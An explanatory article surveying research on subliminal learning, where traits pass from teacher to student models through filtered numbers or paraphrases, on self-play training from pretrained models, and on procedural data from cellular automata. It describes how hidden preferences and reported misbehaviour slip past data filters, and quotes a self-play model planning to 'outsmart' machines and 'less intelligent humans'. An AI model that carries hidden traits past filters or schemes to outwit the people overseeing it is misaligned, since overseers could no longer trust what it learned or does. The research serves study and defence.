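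Students gave "dog" an average probability of 1% after training on the original model's lists, 73% after training on the teacher's own lists, and 46% after training on the redrawn ones, so frequencies alone kept 62% of the effect. Across four animals and three versions of the model, they kept between 40% and 92%. The researchers also randomly reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, which changed which numbers were common but not how uneven the frequencies were. The effect almost disappeared in five of six comparisons, so it matters which numbers are common.

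This result may not generalise, for two reasons. First, the biased teachers had learned to stop early and wrote on average little more than one number per list, while the redrawn lists had about ten. When Tang and colleagues cut the redrawn lists to a single number, the shortened lists kept only 29% of the effect for dogs. Second, frequencies mattered less in other models. Preserving them kept between 5% and 36% of the effect in the larger OLMo models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled numbers across all the responses of GPT-4.1 nano, which preserves the frequencies exactly, the effect fell sharply. So in some models, most of the signal must lie in the sequence.

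People have also given some numbers meanings. In the Book of Revelation, 666 is the number of the beast, and many Americans associate 911 with emergencies and with the attacks of 2001. A filter for digits accepts both. According to Gisler and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations when they tested badly behaved teachers, and the bad behaviour still passed to the student. Such numbers can't have been the only carrier, though they may still contribute when a developer leaves them in.

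A blacklist is a weak remedy. Its author has to know every association that the teacher may have learned, including that many Chinese speakers avoid 4 because it sounds like the word for death, and that readers of Douglas Adams like 42. A blacklist also leaves a trace, because 666 should appear about 100 times in 100,000 numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 999, so its complete absence shows that someone removed it. Nor does a blacklist remove mild preferences such as the human liking for 7, which Ansari found in many models and which would still show in the frequencies of any list they wrote.

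### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

A student trained only on digits will not learn to use language, so a developer who needs language might instead have the model reword existing sentences and check that the meaning stays the same. Gisler and colleagues tested this with 1,000 sentences that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written on subjects such as microscopes. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase every sentence many times, under strict instructions not to alter the meaning. Another model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these, and trained a control in the same way on paraphrases from a teacher that had not been told to love an animal.

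Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did, and students of the eagle-loving teacher named eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were between two and three points. The effect for owls was 3.6 points, which could be chance.

The researchers then changed the source sentences to insults, such as claims that dolphins are bullies or look bloated. The teacher that supposedly loved dolphins paraphrased these faithfully, and its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. For eagles, the gain was 12.8 points. The control, trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults, hardly changed, so the frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the result. A second judge and a check by hand found that seven paraphrases of the dolphin insults, about 0.3% of those accepted, had softened or reversed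 the meaning. That seems too few to matter, but no independent human raters assessed the paraphrases, and a single model served as both teacher and student.

Other work suggests that such filters miss more than they appear to. Feng and colleagues examined a public dataset of answers to ordinary instructions, written by a teacher model told to favour Catholicism. The dataset's creators had used word lists and a language model judge to remove all references to the religion, but about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of these answers, compared with 2% of the others. When the researchers generated the dataset again and filtered it with Gemini, the most responsive students named Catholicism about half as often, although this was a single training run. Some of what passes through natural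 language is therefore ordinary content that a better filter would catch, while the rest got past both judges.

Even without any hidden signal, a paraphrase is unsuitable for a human-free pipeline because it keeps the content of its source, as rephrased web pages do. Model-written code is only somewhat better, because it contains variable names and comments in a human language and usually solves a problem that people have.

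### Whether the training method creates the effect

The strongest attack on these findings came from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. The developer freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is called the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. Most experiments on subliminal learning in open models had used LoRA.

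Nief and colleagues trained students at many LoRA ranks on 10,000 number lists each. Subliminal learning was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks and absent under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the default system prompt, which tells Qwen models that they are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. With this prompt in both training and testing, a student named wolves 50% of the time, up from a baseline of 9%. When the prompt was removed at test time, the rate was 13%. For cats and eagles, the researchers recovered most of the effect by applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen". They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings.

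Feng and colleagues dispute this and convincingly explain the earlier pattern. Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at one learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, but low ranks need a much higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest rank gave the strongest effect. On 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one only 3%. With 500,000 lists, students at every tested rank acquired the preference strongly, as did the fully fine-tuned student. Adding new lists worked much better than repeating a small dataset.

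Tang and colleagues obtained the effect under full fine-tuning with only 10,000 lists, in the small Pythia model. It appeared with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training procedure, but not with the more common AdamW at any of eight learning rates. This is also evidence against Blank and colleagues' argument that only procedures like AdamW, which scale the step for each weight separately, produce the effect. The students that acquired the preference under stochastic gradient descent also became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

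So LoRA isn't necessary, although it makes the effect much easier to produce. A developer who fully fine-tunes a model on 10,000 lists with standard settings will probably see no effect. But even 500,000 lists, at 40 tokens each, are only 20 million tokens, which is small for pretraining. The SYNTH corpus has almost 80 billion. Finding no effect in a small trial is therefore poor evidence that a large corpus is safe. Feng and colleagues draw a similar lesson for audits, since the same data can have almost no effect in one training run and a large effect in another.

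### From one model to another

For human-free training, it matters more whether a trait can pass to a student that is not a copy of the teacher. The evidence is mixed. Blank and colleagues argue that this should not happen, because each model represents a concept by its own directions in activation space. In their experiment, steering an OLMo model with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting number lists written by a Qwen model with the same trait. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

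Tang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They varied the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, the corpus, the size and the architecture, and trained at least a thousand students per condition. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student had. The gains below are in percentage points over a matched control and cover only the successful runs.

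| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
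| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Statistical tests found an effect in every row, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary, but the effect is usually very small without one. With different starting weights and data order, about four runs in five did not count as successes, and the median gain in the rest was less than one point. That is still noticeable against a starting level of 0.1% to 1.2% in the small models. The medians do not rank the conditions fairly, because each depends on how high the best control happened to score. So the 2.5 for different architectures does not mean that preferences pass more easily between architectures than between two versions of Pythia. Many of the strongest results across Pythia models also came from long training that damaged the students' language.

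The effect is more consistent when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled text. Tang and colleagues also had the student write its own continuations of human documents, while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. They excluded any continuation that mentioned an animal, but the teacher's animal preference still passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Filtering the text leaves an obvious route open, because the teacher can raise the probability of "bear" even where the student wrote a different word. When the researchers also excluded animal names from the comparison of probabilities, the effect shrank drastically, though a little of it remained between copies of the same model.

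It is not clear why anything should pass between independently trained models through numbers alone. Both models may have learned similar associations between numbers and words from similar human text. If so, the weak effect across models also comes from human text, and it would occur only in a student that had itself learned from such text.

### Students that start from random weights

All the language-model students described so far had been pretrained on human text. They had already learned what a dolphin is and had some tendency to name one when asked for a favourite animal. The filtered data only strengthened that tendency. The experiments therefore don't show what a student would learn from the filtered data if it started from random weights.

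The nearest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who took models from early in pretraining, paired teachers and students from different stages, and trained each student on its teacher's probabilities. Students that had completed 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost none of the teacher's preference, even when it was strong. Students with 4,000 steps did acquire it. Each step covers about two million tokens, so students became able to pick up the preference between four and eight billion tokens of human text. A teacher with only 2,000 steps could already pass the preference to a more advanced student. If this holds generally, a student must learn quite a lot from human text before it can acquire a hidden preference. But the experiment used one small family of models, and the fine-tuning lasted only 625 steps, far fewer than a developer would use to train a new model.

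Research on unlearning provides a test with students that started from random weights. Unlearning is further training meant to remove an ability from a finished model, but often it only suppresses the ability, which returns after a little retraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used models with suppressed abilities as teachers. It trained students to match the teachers' outputs on the original pretraining data, for as many steps as the original pretraining. One set of experiments used Korean and English text, and the other used arithmetic and English text. The paper then measured how quickly the students relearned the missing ability, compared with the suppressed teachers and with models trained on data filtered to remove the unwanted material. It concluded that training a new student this way makes unlearning harder to reverse. What the teacher still held in its weights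 but no longer showed in its outputs did not reach the student.

This result is encouraging for anyone who worries that a teacher's whole personality is hidden in every number it writes. A student with its own random weights can learn only from the content of the outputs, and training does not pull it towards the teacher's weights as it would a copy of the teacher. Still, a language or a method of calculation takes far more information to convey than a preference between animals, so the result does not settle what happens to small traits. It also concerns only abilities that the teacher had stopped showing. The student could still learn any human content that remained in the outputs, and its training data included human text.

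This suggests that a new network trained only on the numbers from the owl experiment's teacher would learn which numbers that teacher tends to produce. It would have no words, and nothing to connect those tendencies to birds. None of these experiments tested whether the connection could form if a developer later trained the network on language.

### What a filter can certify

A filter can guarantee properties that a program can check in the data, such as that a file contains only digits, that no line matches a known document, or that no word from a list occurs. These guarantees are useful. For example, a network that starts from random weights and receives only digits will not learn the word "nurse" or how to write about its ancestors.

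A filter that looks only at the data cannot determine where they came from. A random number generator could, by chance, produce the same list of numbers as a language model. The filter would have to accept both lists or reject both, even though only the random number generator's list is human-free. Gisler and colleagues therefore suggest tracking where data come from and testing the model that wrote them, known as the teacher. Testing the teacher also has limits. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences passed on those preferences to quite different degrees, depending on the wording of the documents that had instilled them.

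A filter also cannot guarantee that the data contain no hidden statistical pattern. A developer can compare the frequency of each number with what chance would produce, and with enough data this will expose a strong bias. Patterns in the sequence are much harder to exclude. There are a million possible pairs of neighbouring three-digit values, but 10,000 lists of ten numbers contain only 90,000 pairs, so most pairs never occur and nobody can estimate their frequencies. Testing the student afterwards is not conclusive either. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, some students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in reply to everyday questions.

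A filter can even add human influence to data that had none, because many filters use a language model as the judge, and its judgements come from human text. Feng and colleagues studied a method that passes on a preference only by selecting data. It starts from an existing set of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps the pairs where a model told to love owls favours the preferred answer more strongly than it does without that instruction. A student model trained on these pairs acquires the preference for owls, although the selecting model wrote none of the text. Similarly, if a developer generates sequences with a simple program and has a language model choose the most interesting half, each choice can add at most one bit of information derived from human writing.

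A developer can be certain of removing the teacher's influence from a list of numbers only by replacing every number with a value drawn independently of the teacher and setting the list's length independently too. The result is procedural data, which the developer could have produced without the language model.

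## Checking the starting weights: self-play that begins from a pretrained language model

A model can also avoid training on a teacher's text by having no separate teacher. It invents its own exercises, a program marks its answers, and it learns from the marks. Several papers on such methods have "zero data" in their titles, but most of the methods, like the one in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, start from a pretrained model.

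### How the Absolute Zero Reasoner works

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, the Absolute Zero Reasoner. A single language model generates short programming tasks as the proposer and tries to solve them as the solver. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward, then updates the single set of weights used for both roles.

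Every task involves a Python program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. There are three types of task:

- In deduction, the solver receives the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it receives the program and the output and has to find an input. Any input that produces the right output counts.
- In induction, it receives some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests this program on pairs that the solver has not seen.

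One example is a program that adds up the squares of the numbers in a list. In deduction, the solver is given the list [1, 2, 3], and the correct answer is 14. In abduction, the solver is given the output 14, and both [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1] are correct answers. In induction, the solver is given several lists and their totals and has to work out that the program adds squares.

Python also checks each proposed task. It runs the program to see whether it returns something, rejects programs that use certain modules, such as those for dates and random numbers, and runs the program again to make sure the result is the same.

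The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s, which the researchers estimate from eight attempts:

r = 1 − s if s lies between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver never solves (s = 0) or always solves (s = 1). If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, s = 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. The highest possible reward is 0.875, when the solver succeeds exactly once, but very hard tasks are risky because all eight attempts may fail. If the solver has a probability q of succeeding at each attempt, the expected reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, which is highest when q is about 26%. As the solver improves, the proposer has to invent harder tasks to earn the same reward.

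The researchers supplied only one program to start the loop, a function that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it. After training, the version built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Coder averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests, up from 40.2. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size in the comparison, which had learned from 57,000 problems that people had selected.

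### What "zero data" leaves out

The first requirement in the published algorithm is a "pretrained base LLM". Zhao and colleagues used several Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1, all trained on human text. Before self-play began, the coder model scored 40.2, four-fifths of its final score, and already solved 80.5% of the HumanEval+ programming problems.

The loop could not have started without this earlier training. The proposer receives about a page of English instructions asking for a Python program that needs several steps of reasoning. The instructions also suggest techniques such as recursion and dynamic programming. A network with random weights would respond with random tokens, which almost never form a working program. Every response would receive the same penalty for bad formatting. The method learns from differences between rewards, so it would learn nothing.

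The proposer's skill also came largely from pretraining. In one experiment, the researchers trained the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only as a solver and prompted it to propose tasks. Its score still rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles. Most of the gain therefore did not require training the model to propose tasks.

So "zero data" is accurate in the sense that nobody supplied tasks or answers after pretraining. That is an achievement, because good problems are expensive to collect, and the researchers list their starting models openly. But some of their wording goes further, such as a caption about improvement "entirely without human intervention". They also compare their method with AlphaZero, which learned board games from random weights, and the comparison makes "zero data" easy to misread.

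Withholding human tasks at this late stage may not change much. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with programs from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, instead of programs the model wrote. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at roughly the same point, and mathematics scores ended up lower.

### Signs of what the model inherited

Larger models gained more from the same procedure. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. This fits the idea that self-play builds on what a model learned in pretraining, since larger models usually learn more from the same text. But larger models may also learn more from self-play regardless of what they learned before, so the trend alone is weak evidence.

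Comparing models of similar size is more informative. The general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 7.0 points, while the coder version, which had more training on code, gained 10.2. In mathematics, the coder version started behind, at 23.9 against 27.5, and finished slightly ahead, at 39.1 against 38.4. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points. It gained only 4.5 when other researchers trained it on human-selected mathematics problems, so a lack of human tasks does not explain its poor result. The differences must come mainly from the starting weights, which for the two Qwen models differ largely because of the text they had learned from.

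The way the models write is another sign of pretraining. In induction tasks, they often wrote step-by-step plans in comments between the lines of code. Python ignores comments, and the reward does not depend on their wording, so the English language and the custom of explaining code in comments must come from pretraining. Self-play may have made these plans more frequent by reinforcing a habit that helped the models find the right answer. When the researchers removed comments from the proposed programs, performance dropped significantly, and they suspect that the comments had given the solver useful hints.

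The instructions may also have encouraged planning, since they tell the solver to think step by step and suggest testing its program on each input-output pair. Zhao and colleagues call it interesting that a model checked the pairs one by one, but their prompt had suggested this. Separating the possible causes would require counting how often the original model plans and checks under the same prompt.

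Stronger evidence comes from one published solution, in which the model switched to Chinese in the middle of an English explanation to remark that a loop avoids repeated and reversed pairs of numbers. The instructions were in English and Python checked only the answer, so the Chinese almost certainly came from the model's earlier training.

The most striking example comes from the Llama version, 132 steps into training. Its reasoning before proposing a task included a plan to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that would be hard for machine learning models to work out. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and take it as a warning that such systems still need oversight.

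The passage is less alarming in context. The researchers had asked for a difficult puzzle to give a "test subject" as an "I.Q. test", and the reward favoured tasks that the solver usually fails. Those instructions explain the intention to outwit the solver, but nothing in the loop supplied the contempt for "less intelligent humans". Rivalry between clever machines and slower people is a common theme in human writing, so the model probably learned it there. Reinforcement learning could still have made such remarks more frequent if they accompanied tasks that earned a high reward. One passage is not enough to tell whether this happened, but it does show that a run without human-written exercises can still produce reasoning about how to outwit people, which Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid by keeping human models out of AI systems.

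### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If self-play creates new abilities, the reasoning of such a model may depend little on human text, even if its language depends on it heavily. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Many of them use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

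Suppose that a base model, the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

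Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 elementary problems it rarely got right and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that current methods mostly make a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. By contrast, they found that training on a stronger model's output can add new reasoning patterns, which fits the evidence that a student model acquires knowledge from its teacher. Several of these researchers also worked on *Absolute Zero*,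 which appeared a month later.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, applied the same test to the Absolute Zero Reasoner itself, using the coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Self-play improved results for small k. The base models did better for large k, but that difference was not statistically significant. They also found that self-play left about 46% of the larger model's weights unchanged.

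Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play cannot produce any solution that the base model gives zero probability. This is correct, but it rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. In practice, self-play depends on a successful attempt turning up during training.

More recent work supports the view that much of the ability is already in the pretrained model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of the version given further training. A model cannot learn mathematics from two tokens, so they must be prompting it to use something it had already learned. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changed which outputs a model produced,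 but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *OMEGA* (2025) finds strong gains on familiar types of mathematics problem, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

By contrast, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and with new arrangements of operations. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that training a model on simple steps it can already solve lets it build chains of reasoning that were absent before. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end.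 The network may have used these features for something else before, so this does not prove that training created them.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows that whether training gives a model a new ability depends on how "new" is defined. It tested a behaviour that a small Qwen model produced only about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when the model was rewarded only for complete success, but succeeded nearly 50% of the time when the model also earned partial credit. Yet at 0.5% per attempt, the base model would have a 99% chance of producing the behaviour at least once in 1,024 attempts, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues it already had the ability. Partial credit can also bring in human knowledge if a person has to specify which intermediate steps deserve it.

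The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a model learns a new action once training has included enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. The researchers could calculate the necessary number in advance, and it held across model sizes and training settings. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly concludes that the result depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Reinforcement learning probably does combine skills in new ways, but mainly skills the model already has.

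The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to whether the training is human-free. Even if self-play adds abilities, it builds them on skills from pretraining and doesn't remove the rest of what the model learned about people.

### Later systems and a start from random weights

Later systems have kept both the method and the vocabulary. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model improve by competing against itself, but they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already pretrained and tuned to follow instructions. The subtitle of *J-Zero* (2026) contains "self-evolution from zero data", and the paper cites R-Zero and G-Zero, whose titles also contain "from zero data".

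The phrase "zero data" can also describe a run that starts without a pretrained model. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two small networks together, both from random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner practises predicting the bytes that these programs output. The researchers designed the language so that every sequence of instructions runs, which avoids the problem that would stop the Absolute Zero Reasoner if it started from random weights. The generator earns a high reward for programs whose output continues what the learner has recently been learning, and little for pure noise or sequences the learner has already mastered.

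The learner steadily improved at predicting web text, images and recorded speech during the run, although it had never trained on any of them. It was far from being a chatbot, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers stress that it cannot learn facts about a particular world this way. Some human information entered indirectly, because they chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which worked best on web text and DNA. This adds very little information, since a choice among 64 settings, for example, conveys at most six bits.

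Cowsik and colleagues note that most earlier self-play with language models began from pretrained models. They name one exception, a 2024 system by Poesia and colleagues that learned to propose and prove mathematical statements.

### Asking about step zero

Judging a claim of "zero data" requires knowing what data the developers used to train the weights before step zero. This information is often in the list of models or in the first line of the algorithm, where Zhao and colleagues put it. If a paper is vague, its prompts and results usually show whether the weights were pretrained, because a network with random weights cannot follow instructions in English or solve most of a set of programming problems before its training starts.

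This check applies to every network in the loop, including any separate model that proposes tasks or judges answers. If one of them started from an existing model, the reader has to check that model too, and so on until each line of training reaches random weights. If any stage of that training used human text, the exercises and solutions the system generates are model-written text and not human-free data.

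## Generating data with simple programs

Nobody has to trace a model's history if no trained model helps make the data. Procedural data come from an explicit algorithm, often short enough to print on one page, and a source of random numbers. Developers can generate as much as they like at almost no cost. But most of a simple program's output is either trivial or unpredictable, and a network learns little from either.

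### A random network that sets the rule

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty with a cellular automaton whose rule changes from one sequence to the next. Its grid has 12 rows and 12 columns, opposite edges count as neighbours, and every cell is in one of ten states. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of the eight cells around it. The rule is a small neural network with roughly 600 weights, because a table would need an outcome for each of the billion combinations of states these nine cells can take. The network scores the ten possible next states, and the cell nearly always moves to the one with the highest score.

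The network is never trained, though the word "neural" might worry an auditor. It is only a convenient way to pick a rule at random. The program draws the network's weights at random, keeps them fixed while the grid evolves, and draws new ones for the next sequence.

The program makes each training sequence as follows:

1. It draws random weights for the rule and a random state for each of the 144 cells.
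2. It applies the rule to all cells at once, over and over, and stores every grid.
3. It cuts each grid into 36 blocks of 2 by 2 cells and turns each block into one token. Four cells with ten states each have 10,000 combinations, so there are 10,000 tokens. A block with the states 3, 1, 4 and 1 becomes token 1413, with the first cell as the last digit.
4. It writes the 36 tokens row by row between a start marker and an end marker, and joins the grids into a sequence of at most 2,048 tokens. That is enough for 53 complete grids.
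5. It compresses the sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program. If the result is more than half the original size, it keeps the sequence. Otherwise it starts again with a new rule.

The last step is needed because many random rules soon freeze the grid or make it repeat, and a network trained on such sequences would learn little more than copying. An ordinary processor can generate the dataset of 164 million tokens in minutes.

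A language model then trains on these sequences by predicting the next token, as it would with text. It can't predict the first grid, which is random. After that, it can predict a block only by working out the rule from the earlier grids. Memorising rules would not help much, because each sequence has its own rule.

### Brackets, sorting and Rule 110

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared ten simpler generators, none of which needs a neural network. One writes balanced brackets of several kinds, such as "([{}])" but not "([)]". At each position, it opens a new bracket with a probability of 49% or closes the most recent open one, until the remaining space is just enough to close everything. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to keep track of the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be far back in the 128-token sequence.

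Several generators produce a random list of symbols, a separator and a transformed version of the list. The sorting generator, for example, follows "3, 1, 2" with "1, 2, 3", and the copying generator repeats the list unchanged. Others reverse the list, delete repeated symbols, or merge two lists without repeats. The training program penalizes errors only in the transformed part, because the random list is unpredictable.

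Rule 110 is a cellular automaton with a single row of cells, each either 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so there are eight possible patterns. The cell becomes 0 after 111, 100 or 000, and 1 after the other five. Starting from 00010, the row becomes 00110, then 01110, then 11010. This simple rule can in principle carry out any computation, given a long enough row and a suitable starting pattern.

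Lee and colleagues prefer their random networks to formal languages, such as bracket languages, because formal languages offer little variety and no systematic way to vary the difficulty. With automata, a developer can adjust the difficulty by changing the number of states or the compression threshold. But all of these generators produce human-free data.

### How a few lines of code can teach a large network

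It is not obvious that any of this could be worth learning. A deterministic procedure cannot increase the entropy of its input, and nearly everything in one of Lee and colleagues' sequences follows from about 600 random weights and 144 random cells. A network with billions of weights would seem to have nothing to learn from these sequences beyond the generator itself.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) answer in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this reasoning assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer can calculate the output from the rule and the starting cells alone. A real network can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it has to find regularities that make the output easier to predict. The researchers call the amount of this learnable structure "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity.

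To define it, they consider all programs P that assign probabilities to a dataset X and run within a time limit T. Among these, they take the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program,

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

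S_T is the epiplexity and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable within the time limit.

Suppose a dataset has a million bits. With a 100-bit program that treats every bit as a coin toss, encoding the data still takes a million bits, for a total of 1,000,100. A 50,000-bit program that captures some patterns reduces the encoding to 600,000 bits, for a total of 650,000. A 200,000-bit program that captures more patterns reduces it to 500,000, for a total of 700,000. If these are the only programs that run within the time limit, the 50,000-bit program is best because it gives the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000. With a longer time limit, a short program that simulates the generator might give a smaller total, and the epiplexity would shrink to the length of that program.

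High epiplexity requires data that are neither too simple nor too random. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost none, since a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Coin tosses also have almost none, because no program can predict them better than guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographically secure random number generator behaves like coin tosses for any observer limited to a practical amount of computation, even though a short program and a short key produce it.

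They demonstrated the difference with three automata of the same kind as Rule 110, whose programs differ only in how they treat eight patterns. For each automaton, a language model received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern, and the model learned it almost at once. The model made no progress with Rule 30, because its output is chaotic and seems to have no shortcut. Only Rule 54 gave the model a lot to learn, and the loss kept falling slowly as training continued.

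The loss curve also gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. The estimate is the area between the curve and its final level, found by subtracting the finished model's loss from the current model's loss on the new data at each step and adding up the differences. If the loss falls evenly from 4 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The area is small for Rule 15 because the loss falls so fast, and for Rule 30 because it never falls. This estimate is usually several times higher than that of a stricter method, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order, so developers can compare generators using ordinary training runs.

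A compression filter like Lee and colleagues' removes sequences that are too regular, like those of Rule 15, but it can't separate useful complexity from chaos, since both compress badly. This matters less for their data because the model predicts one step at a time, and even a chaotic rule is easy to apply once. When Finzi and colleagues reduced the task for Rule 30 to eight steps, their model predicted the result as well as is theoretically possible. It did worse when it had to work backwards from the result to the starting row, so the order in which a generator writes its data also affects what a network can learn.

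This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because automaton output contains no information about human text, however much structure a network finds in it. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity measures how much a model learns, not whether what it learns is useful for a given task.

### A head start in learning language

Most experiments use pre-pretraining to test whether procedural data is useful. This is a short stage of training on that data before ordinary pretraining on text or code. After training a network on automata, Lee and colleagues replaced its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) and its output layer with random values, because automaton tokens don't correspond to words. They kept the rest of what the network had learned.

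The table gives the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion parameters, depending on what they trained on first. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average penalty. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 14 equally likely tokens. All the models had the same amount of training in the first stage, except those that started directly on the main data. C4 is a general collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational ones.

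| Main training data | No first stage | Automata | Brackets | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (OpenWebText) | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 | 14.66 |
| Mathematics (OpenWebMath) | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 | 8.16 |
| Code (CodeParrot) | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

Training on data from automata lowered the perplexity by 4% to 6%. The gain held in a larger test with 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens of text, where the baseline needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity. A 6% drop is modest, equal to about 0.06 in the average penalty, but the 164 million automaton tokens that produced it were a tiny part of the training.

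Lee and colleagues were most surprised that training first on automata worked better than training first on text. They gave some models ten times as much web text in the first stage, 1.6 billion tokens, and let them keep their embeddings. The model that started on automata still finished with 5% lower perplexity than the one that started on FineWeb-Edu. They suggest that a network at first learns mostly shallow patterns from text, such as which words tend to appear next to each other, while every automaton requires it to infer a new rule.

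The comparison does not mean that automata could replace text. As the table shows, training first on a small amount of web text did not change the final perplexity on OpenWebText. The models were about to train on nine billion tokens of similar text, so a little more taught them almost nothing new, while the automata gave them practice that text offers less directly.

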